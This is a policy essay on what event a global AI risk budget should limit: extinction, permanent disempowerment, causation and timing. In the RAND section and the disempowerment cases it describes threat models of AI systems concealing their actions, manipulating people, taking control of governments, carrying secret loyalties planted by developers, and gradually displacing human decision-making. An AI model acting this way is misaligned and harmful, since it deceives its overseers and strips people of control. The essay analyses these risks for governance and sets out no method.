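# What should count as a catastrophe in a global limit on AI risk

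## What a risk budget is and what its definition must settle

A global AI risk budget is an agreed ceiling on the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe within a set period. In symbols, the condition is

P(E within T) ≤ b

where E is the event that the parties want to prevent, T is the period and b is the ceiling. If E is human extinction caused by AI, T is the next hundred years and b is one in a thousand, the parties undertake to keep the probability that AI kills everyone in that century at or below 0.1%. A ceiling of 0.1% might be reckless for that event and unattainable for a milder one, so nobody can judge b before knowing E.

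People compare a risk budget with a temperature target because each reduces a broad danger to one figure that states can test their policies against. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C" (AirClim, *Global climate targets*), and *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, calls for an AI treaty with common definitions and thresholds. The comparison is weakest on measurement. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, contrasts AI with climate science, where researchers model risk through observable quantities such as temperature and sea level. Nobody has an equivalent quantity for AI catastrophe, so the parties would have to define in words what they are limiting.

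Four candidates for E recur in the debate. Human extinction is the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people survive. A global catastrophe short of extinction is worldwide harm from which humanity may recover, such as the death of a tenth of all people. A mass-casualty event is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than a stated number of people, which may be as low as a few dozen.

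### What governments and companies have agreed so far

No international agreement sets a risk budget for AI. The closest equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish thresholds at which "severe risks" from its models would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to withhold a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The full text, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI but not severity. The law firm Freshfields reads the promise as covering risks that each company itself deems intolerable. Each signatory could therefore choose a different event to set thresholds for. Signatories also don't have to state a probability, since a closing note allows them to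 express thresholds in terms of model capabilities, safeguards or deployment contexts instead.

Governments went a little further at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They have not produced a common number since. Nine governments and nine companies signed the most recent declaration on 9 November 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It commits them to common evaluation methods and to sharing warnings of serious harm, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it has no shared risk limits.

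Individual companies have supplied parts of the formula. An early Anthropic policy, examined in Tech Policy Press' *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, gave examples of a catastrophe as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. This is usable as E, but it has no b. Other companies have offered less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from a reference to "severe public safety risks".

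The closest current proposal to a true budget covers only the United States. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that independent assessors could hold each company to less than 1% existential risk per month. The economist Li Gan then modelled such a ceiling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), keeping a figure close to 1% but defining the event as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The two events overlap heavily but are not the same. If a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen and killed everyone, that would be an existential catastrophe with no loss of control.

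### The choices inside an event definition

A usable definition has to specify at least the kind of harm, its minimum size, the causal link to AI, the time period, whether the harm must be permanent, and who decides that it has happened. Suppose the parties start from this sample definition: *within the next ten years, at least one million people die who would not have died without a frontier AI model, and an international panel confirms it.* The table changes one element at a time and gives a case that counts as a catastrophe under one version but not the other.

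| Choice | In the sample | Small change | Case affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths | Deaths, or damage above $500 billion | A cyberattack that cripples a continent's power grids but kills few people now counts |
| Minimum size | One million | Ten million | An engineered pandemic that kills three million no longer counts |
| Causal link | No deaths without the model | The model contributed to the deaths | An attack by experts who used the model only to save time now counts |
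| Period | Ten years | One year | An attack that takes three years to prepare no longer counts |
| Permanence | Not required | The harm must be irreversible | A pandemic from which societies recover no longer counts |
| Who decides | An international panel | The model's developer | A pandemic of disputed origin may count under one judge and not the other |

Causation is probably the hardest of these to draft. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. They regard this as a minimum, because a general-purpose technology contributes slightly to an enormous number of harms. They suggest counting only first-order effects, which would include deaths caused by a malicious user but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI systems, though they admit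 that the distinction can be unclear.

Many of the dangers also exist without AI. Terrorists sought biological weapons before language models existed, so a limit on all biological attacks would blame AI for risks it did not create. For such cases, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, meaning the increase that AI causes, in absolute rather than relative terms. (A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.) The size of the increase depends on the baseline, which might be a world with no advanced AI, today's world, or a world in which competitors have already released similar models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises AI developers for using marginal risk inconsistently.

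The last of these baselines would be a serious mistake for a global budget. Suppose three companies' models give a would-be attacker equal help, and any one of the models would be enough. Each company compares the world with its model to the world with only its rivals' models, and correctly reports a marginal risk of zero. The reported risks then total zero, even though the models have made the world more dangerous. A global budget therefore needs a baseline that excludes every system it is meant to cover.

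Drafters must choose the length of the period and say what has to fall inside it. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit companies' yearly planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. One remedy is to count the year in which a developer releases the model and follow the consequences for longer. Another is to lengthen the period, but estimates would then have to reach further into an uncertain future. Territory is easier to settle, since companies offer their models across the world and harm can occur anywhere, so a global budget has little reason to exclude any place.

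The parties need a body to estimate the probability of a catastrophe beforehand and a body, possibly the same one, to rule on the facts afterwards. A developer has an interest in both answers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 expert respondents generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey question was about drafting limits, but the worry about self-interest applies at least as strongly to a ruling that a particular company's model caused a disaster.

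### Two pieces of arithmetic

The first rule concerns events that contain one another. If every case of event A is also a case of event B, then A cannot be more probable than B:

if A ⊆ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

For a fixed b, a broader definition of catastrophe sets a stricter limit. If AI causes human extinction within fifty years, it also kills at least a tenth of humanity within fifty years, so extinction cannot be more probable than the wider event. A 1% ceiling on the wider event therefore also caps extinction at 1%, but the same ceiling on extinction alone would let the wider event be more likely than 1%.

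The rule holds only when the other terms match. Extinction within a century is not a subset of global catastrophe within a decade, and extinction from any AI-related cause is not a subset of a category restricted to deliberate misuse. The four candidates also do not all nest within one another. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths, so disempowerment is not a subset of global catastrophe. Even a mass-casualty definition, the least severe of the four, might not cover every extinction, because it requires a "single incident" and a slow extinction could have many separate causes.

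The second rule converts an annual probability into a cumulative one. Let p be the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The probability of escaping it for one year is 1 − p, and for n years (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that it happens at some point in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An annual probability of 0.1% gives a cumulative probability of about 7.2% over 75 years, roughly a human lifetime, because 0.999⁷⁵ is about 0.928. To keep the 75-year probability down to 0.1%, the annual probability would have to be about one in 75,000. Bridge engineers make the same conversion. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* lists an American target for bridges of roughly three in a million a year, or 2.3 in ten thousand over a 75-year service life.

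A risk that looks small over a short period can become large over a longer one. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. The proposal by Lifland and colleagues also applies to each company separately, while a global budget has to cap the total risk. If five companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the combined probability over a year would be about 45%.

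The formula assumes the same p every year, which is doubtful for AI. Gan distinguishes the risk that builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use from the risk that comes with each step to a more capable model. If the steps contribute most of the risk, it will be concentrated in years of fast progress. A 75-year ceiling of 7.2% would let the world take nearly all of that risk in one year, while an annual ceiling of 0.1% would not, even though both allow the same total over 75 years. A treaty would have to specify which limit applies.

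### Events that can happen again and events that cannot

Human extinction and permanent disempowerment can each happen only once, so a limit on either has to be a limit on its probability. An incident that kills a hundred people can recur, and a limit on the probability of at least one soon stops being informative as such incidents become more common. *Dark Speculation* models these harms with a compound Poisson process, a simple model from insurance in which events arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. If the average is λ events a year, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). Going from two events a year to five multiplies the expected number of disasters by two and a half, but raises the probability of at least one in a year only from 86% to just over 99%.

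A ceiling on the probability of "at least one" event has a further defect when the event can recur, because after the first occurrence it no longer restrains anything for the rest of the period. A limit on frequency, such as no more than one event per decade on average, still applies to the second and the tenth. For very rare events the two kinds of limit are nearly equivalent, since a rate of one per thousand years gives an annual probability of almost exactly 0.1%. The difference matters in practice for mass-casualty events with a low death toll. Global catastrophe is an intermediate case, because a civilisation that lost a tenth of its people could suffer the same loss again, but few people would draft a treaty to limit how often that happens.

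### Limits on risk, on capabilities and on computing power

Many of the limits that policy documents call risk thresholds are limits on something other than risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, and a risk budget is a risk threshold. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. For example, the EU's AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a class that may pose systemic risk.

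Limits on capabilities or compute are easily confused with limits on risk. Before the 2025 summit in Paris, *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, urged states to adopt international risk thresholds, beginning with interim ones: a ceiling on training compute and capabilities such as self-replication. Such limits may well be sensible, but they do not fix a level of risk. The danger from a given capability also depends on how many people want to abuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared, so the probability of catastrophe can vary greatly even when the models are identical.

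Regulators use these substitutes because they can check them. Training compute is easy to measure, and evaluators can test capabilities, whereas estimates of catastrophic risk rely on little incident data and much expert judgement. A company facing a strict risk threshold also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first define an acceptable risk, then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to the harm, and then set capability thresholds at the points where the risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises an expert discussion in which participants found it difficult to translate risk thresholds into capability thresholds. This translation is impossible if nobody has specified the harm.

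For that reason, Koessler and colleagues say regulators must settle the type of risk, meaning which scenarios are in scope, before they ask how much risk is acceptable. Safety engineers already work in this order. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear industry in which the analyst starts with a "top event", such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst has to choose the top event before building the tree and assigning probabilities to it.

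The right level for a limit also depends on its scope. American regulators once limited three dangers of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the overall allowance about the same. If they had kept the old figure for the combined limit, they would have cut the allowance by two-thirds. The drafters of an AI risk budget would face the same adjustment if they extended a ceiling on biological attacks to cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

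## Human extinction as the event

The case for a budget that limits only human extinction has three premises: extinction is the worst thing AI could cause, or close to it; nearly everyone wants to avoid it; and drafters can define it more easily than any rival event. Critch and Krueger (2020) cited the last two, as "relative concreteness, and agreeability", when they confined the research agenda in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to extinction. Political appeals have also focused on extinction. In May 2023, according to Brookings, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the likelihood of extinction on the current course unacceptable and urges the United States to prepare for international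 agreements.

### Is it the worst outcome, and does everyone want to avoid it?

Extinction is the only disaster that leaves nobody who might rebuild. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) concludes that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. Philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most people do not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. A limit on extinction does not require settling that dispute, since extinction only has to be bad enough to be worth limiting. But the finality of extinction is a much weaker reason to limit nothing else, because a future in which nearly everyone lives in permanent misery might be worse than no future at all.

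Most people surveyed, though not nearly all, think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people. In each country, about 69–70% said extinction within a hundred years would be bad, 6–9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Support for prevention looks stronger. In one of Schubert and colleagues' studies, Americans averaged 6 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent extinction. But when Coleman and colleagues had another group of Americans rank eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Voters might well endorse an extinction limit but resist paying much for it.

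A few people favour extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 and imagines how the wish for extinction could spread, for instance among people who want to punish humanity for past genocides or to end human suffering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who would let AI systems take humanity's place. Some oppose any violence against people but still accept the replacement. Successionists are a problem for the third premise as well as the second, because they would not agree that replacement by machines is the event to prevent.

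### Whose extinction?

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) first considers defining existential catastrophe as "the extinction of the human species". She then changes this definition in three ways.

The first concerns timing. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so this definition makes an existential catastrophe inevitable. The catastrophe would be dying out early, so Greaves adds the word "premature".

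Greaves then drops the reference to our species. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists classed them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nobody would have suffered a loss. She extends the point to replacement by genetically enhanced humans or by AI. She argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have the two properties that make humans special, intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly). This suggests referring instead to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

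The last phrase is also wrong, because location has no moral importance in itself. An empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people had settled happily on other planets. However, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of ours. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

A risk budget needs little of this refinement. A limit on extinction by AI within the next hundred years already excludes the end of the universe and, for practical purposes, evolution. If some people live on Mars by then, "all humans" includes them. The only change that matters is counting machine successors as survivors, which loosens the limit. Greaves's event, the end of all Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, requires that all humans die, but all humans could die while machine successors survive. A 0.1%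 ceiling on that event therefore allows a higher probability that everyone dies.

### Four hard cases

The table applies both wordings to cases that a treaty might have to settle.

| Case | Death of all humans | Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand people survive a disaster | Does not count | Does not count |
| Nobody can have children any more | Counts only when the last person dies | Counts only when the last person dies |
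| Births dwindle over centuries, partly because of AI | Counts only at the end, if AI counts as the cause | Counts only at the end, if AI counts as the cause |
| Machines replace humanity | Counts | Counts only if the machines are not sentient |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as having no living member of *Homo sapiens* left. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone except 5,000 people on remote islands would not meet that definition. There is a good reason to exclude it, since a population of that size might recover. But the limit would then leave out the worst disaster in history only because the infection missed a few islands. Drafters could instead count any disaster that leaves fewer than, say, 10,000 people alive, but that threshold would be arbitrary and the event would no longer be extinction.

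If all births stopped, humanity could take more than a century to die out. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculated what would have happened if births had stopped in 2024. About 4.5 billion people would still be alive in 2064, and the last would die in 2134, assuming nobody lives past 110. They say extinction could come much sooner, around 2089, if society collapsed as the population aged. On the longer estimate, a limit on extinction within a hundred years would miss universal sterilisation even if it happened on the first day of that period. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that lost fertility is not yet extinction, because the outcome still depends on the technology and treatments available to the survivors. A treaty could also count events within the period that make later extinction practically certain, but somebody would then have to judge whether extinction was that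 certain, and the definition would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

If extinction came through a gradual fall in births, its cause would be as hard to settle as its timing. Swanson and Tayman found that the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024. If it kept falling by the same proportion every five years, there would be 2.8 billion people in 2124 and none by 2394. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because it extends a five-year trend for nearly four centuries and treats humanity as one population, with no separate allowance for communities that continue to have large families. If AI companions accounted for part of the decline, extinction would still come centuries after any plausible budget period, and AI would probably fail the but-for test, because births were already falling without it. Extinction would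 also result from billions of private choices, and many people would hesitate to call that a catastrophe caused by AI.

The two wordings disagree only about machine successors, and applying Greaves's wording to them requires knowing whether a machine is sentient. No test for this is generally accepted. Greaves adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create many flourishing beings of some other kind. Critch and Krueger raise a related puzzle about a world in which no biological humans remain but digital copies of human minds survive. They leave it open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to safety.

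Greaves's wording was reasonable for a research agenda but would be dangerous in a treaty. A developer could argue that a system likely to kill everyone was within the limit because the system itself was sentient. Greaves was asking what would be bad from an impartial point of view, while governments act for living people, most of whom want to stay alive. For a risk budget, "the death of all humans" is the better wording. Sienicki and Sienicki make this easier to accept by separating the biological event from the judgement that it destroys humanity's future. Parties could agree to limit the risk of that event even if they disagreed about the judgement.

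### From a disaster to extinction

Evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction. People live all over the world, some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument at each step of a chain, which for extinction runs roughly as follows:

dangerous AI process → effects in the real world → spread on a large scale → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed preservation or recovery → extinction

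If an attacker designs a pathogen with the help of AI, several more steps have to follow before it causes human extinction. The attacker has to produce and release it, and it has to spread between continents. Quarantines and vaccines have to fail, so that billions die. The disease or its aftermath then has to kill everyone in the communities that sealed themselves off in time. Proof that a model can design the pathogen is evidence for the first step but little evidence for the last. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the chain is only illustrative, since steps can coincide and extinction could happen during the catastrophe rather than after it.

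They also give the accounting in probabilities. For extinction alone it is

P(X) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(X without C)

where X is extinction, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction if C happens. The last term covers routes with no such catastrophe, such as a slow fall in births. Suppose that this term is negligible, that the probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and that 2% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The probability of extinction is then 0.1%. (Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities; the figures here are only an example.)

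### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this. It examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and it did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

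Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI system would have to infect or kill in some other way.

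The team concluded that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans produce in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it.

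Vermeer's team concludes that AI could not cause extinction in any of these scenarios without four things: the objective of causing it, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team also finds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Overall, it judges that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, but possible.

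The findings about warheads and gases concern physical limits, so they do not depend much on how capable AI was in 2025. The requirement for a deliberate objective is less secure, because it comes from the three scenarios the team chose. Critch and Krueger describe developers who pursue other goals and cause extinction as a side effect. They also imagine automated companies that gradually build an economy able to grow without people, leaving humanity with nothing to bargain with. If such an economy took over the land and energy that people need, it could kill them without any person or machine intending it.

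The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the study on different grounds. It argues that AI systems in control of the world could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. They would also have no need to hurry, since humanity would probably never regain control. This answers the problem of isolated survivors well, because they could hide from a pandemic for a year but hardly from a hostile ruler for centuries. But AI would first have to take control, which is also difficult, and the point about time does not explain why a system in control would want everyone dead. The argument also raises a problem for an extinction limit, which would not count the extinction if humanity lost control within the budget period but died out long after it.

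### Objections to limiting only extinction

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, so it would not count towards a limit on extinction risk. Critch and Krueger offer a partial reply, which is that many of the principles for reducing extinction risk also apply to lesser global catastrophes. This is true of measures that act early, such as preventing the release of a pathogen, but not of those that only help some people survive a catastrophe. In the example above, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance that it ends in extinction gave an extinction risk of 0.1%. If governments built enough remote shelters to cut the second figure to 0.2%, the chance of a catastrophe that killed billions could rise to 50% while the extinction risk stayed at 0.1%, within the parties' limit.

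Permanent tyranny would not count either. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take lasting control of the world, and that of a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns. She takes these cases to show that extinction is too narrow to define existential catastrophe, and turns instead to definitions based on lost value or potential. A defender could reply that a definition based on extinction lets parties with different values agree on what they are limiting, since Greaves notes that only such definitions are free of value judgements. But she also notes that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are still likely to regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Some parties might therefore care more about a takeover, which the treaty would omit, than about extinction. Ease of agreement is a good reason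 to include extinction in a budget, but not to leave tyranny out.

Experience also cannot show whether the world is meeting the limit. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, describes deep uncertainty and methodological challenges. Even a long record of survival proves little. Critch and Krueger use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials as 1/(n + 2). They apply it to humanity's survival of natural hazards over the past hundred centuries and get 1/102, or about 1% for the next century. Ten years without extinction by a new technology would give 1/12, or about 8% for the next year, which is far too crude to show whether the world is meeting a limit of 0.1% a century. An extinction would also leave nobody to rule on whether it had occurred, whereas a panel could rule afterwards on whether a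 pandemic had killed a million people.

Researchers can still test parts of the chain separately, much as nuclear engineers estimate the risk of core damage from the failure rates of a reactor's components. They can measure whether a model helps people make pathogens, how quickly health authorities detect an outbreak, and whether operators can shut down a system that misbehaves. The final steps, in which the last survivors fail to recover, would remain a matter of argument because humanity has never gone through them.

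## Permanent disempowerment and the loss of humanity's future

A limit on extinction risk would not cover permanent tyranny. To cover it, treaty drafters might limit the risk of existential catastrophe, a wider concept that includes outcomes that destroy humanity's future whether or not people survive. Or they could limit the risk of permanent disempowerment, which concerns who holds power rather than how well the future goes. Either way, they would have to define "permanent".

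### Bostrom and Ord on lost potential

The wider concept goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described threats that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk* (2013) limits the first half to premature extinction and changes the second to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord includes nearly complete destruction, such as a collapse of civilisation with only a remote chance of recovery, but leaves the threshold vague.

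These outcomes differ from other horrors because they are permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from it. An outcome can be an existential catastrophe without causing suffering. Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress as one, if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may feel no immediate harm but loses most of what life could have offered.

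### Judging a catastrophe by its outcome or its prospects

Greaves finds "potential" unclear and tries definitions based on value instead. In the simplest, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". She measures that value by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

Under this definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on its outcome. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and looks certain to last. If it falls after twenty years, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, but nobody could have known that when it happened. Even a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road would be one if it changed which people were later born and so led to a permanent dictatorship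 a century later. Greaves considers this strange but perhaps harmless.

Her alternative judges an event by its prospects at the time. It uses expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but considers 50% reasonable too.

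In a simple example, immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future has an expected value of 100. A permanent dictatorship also has a value of 0, while a temporary one barely reduces the future's value. A takeover with a 60% chance of being permanent cuts the expected value to 40. With α at 50%, it is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if the regime later falls. If the chance were 40%, the expected value would fall only to 60, and the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe even if the regime lasted forever.

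The choice affects how much of a risk budget each takeover would use. Suppose each has a 1% probability. If we judge by outcome, the first adds 0.6 percentage points to the total risk and the second adds 0.4. If we judge by prospects, the first adds the full 1 point and the second adds nothing. The outcome version is better for a limit on probability, because a takeover that falls just short of a threshold still adds to the total. The prospects version is more useful to a panel that has to rule soon after the event.

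Any ruling also depends on what the panel knows. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If the public discovers the truth thirty years later, its estimate of humanity's prospects will collapse. A definition based on that estimate would wrongly treat the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. This gives the right date for a treaty with a fixed period, because a lock-in that happens in 2040 is counted in 2040 even if people learn of it in 2070.

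Greaves then returns to "potential" and considers three meanings. It could mean the best future that is still possible, but that future remains possible even under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. It could mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, but this leaves out some of the most worrying cases, in which a regime stays in power because humanity does not act wisely. The third meaning is expected value, and she prefers to use that term directly.

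Greaves ultimately defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She includes "permanent" to exclude cases such as one where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal. The expected loss could be as great as that from extinction, but she excludes the case because it is unrealistic and she wants the definition to focus on real dangers.

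### Definitions without value judgements

Parties that adopted any of these definitions would have to agree on what makes a future valuable, which a purely descriptive definition would avoid. Greaves reports two possible advantages of a descriptive definition, suggested to her by Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Scientists could discuss the event in settings that discourage value judgements, and people with different values might agree on which events count even if they disagreed about how bad those events were. She finds neither argument persuasive, but she accepts that descriptive wording can direct attention to the cases that matter most, although it usually narrows the definition.

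A treaty's definition of catastrophe can be narrower than a philosophical one. Permanent disempowerment can be identified largely by facts, such as whether people have any way to remove a regime. Governments might agree on those facts even if they never agree on the value of the next million years.

### Who loses power, over what, and to whom

Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of influence over the long-term direction of civilisation. People could therefore be healthy and rich but still disempowered.

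Permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe overlap, but each can happen without the other. If a kind and competent AI system ruled the world forever, humanity would be disempowered, but the future might be excellent. If people freely and irrevocably gave up technological progress, they might lose most of their potential without handing power to anyone. So a limit on the risk of one does not automatically limit the risk of the other.

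"Humanity" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret, because humanity has never held power collectively. Most people have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, and many live under governments they cannot vote out. If the definition required everyone to have a say, humanity would already be disempowered, but if it required only that at least one person had a say, a world dictator would satisfy it. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed. A workable answer is that power must not rest permanently with a small group, whatever form of government each country has. Autocratic states could sign a treaty with that wording without condemning their own systems of government.

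For Sienicki and Sienicki, people keep meaningful influence if they can shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, even if they do not supervise every action of an AI system or understand every part of the infrastructure. Power could pass to AI systems, to a few people, or to nobody in particular if markets and bureaucracies kept running without human direction.

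### Four cases

If AI systems seized control of governments and armies and nobody could dislodge them, people would be disempowered however well the systems treated them. A treaty should count this loss of power as a catastrophe in itself. A definition based on value would not count it if the systems ruled well enough, but nobody could be confident in advance that they would do so for centuries.

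In the second case, a small group of people uses AI to take power permanently. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that the people who controlled the first superintelligence might choose its goals and form a world government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes to such a seizure of power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people deploy, including military systems. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

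In all three routes, a would-be dictator no longer needs the cooperation of many people, which has traditionally been an obstacle to tyranny. None of the routes requires an AI system to disobey its controllers, so a limit on loss of control would not cover them. A limit worded as "humanity loses power" would not cover them either if read literally, because the rulers are human. For the other eight billion people, a human ruler would differ little from a machine, so drafters should write "everyone outside a small group" instead of "humanity". A coup in one country would still fall outside a global limit unless the new rulers went on to dominate the world.

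People who freely delegate decisions to AI advisers that serve them well are not disempowered as long as they can dismiss the advisers and manage without them. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes losing potential from keeping it but never using it well. But a legal right to take decisions back may not be enough. If no official has drafted a law unaided for forty years, parliament may be unable to use that right. A panel would have to assess whether people could take decisions back in practice, perhaps by asking ministries to run without their AI systems for a month. Delegation could still be disempowerment if a generation voted to make it irreversible, because the vote would also bind people who have not been born.

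Finally, people may live comfortably but be unable to change course. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but AI systems make a growing share of decisions and direct the economy towards their own purposes. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to obtain food and other necessities. They compare the relative form to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

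A treaty should count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if people live comfortably, because people who cannot change their situation have no protection if the comfort ends. Some people would not call such a future a catastrophe, and on Greaves's definition the answer depends on how much better the alternatives were.

### Losing control without a takeover

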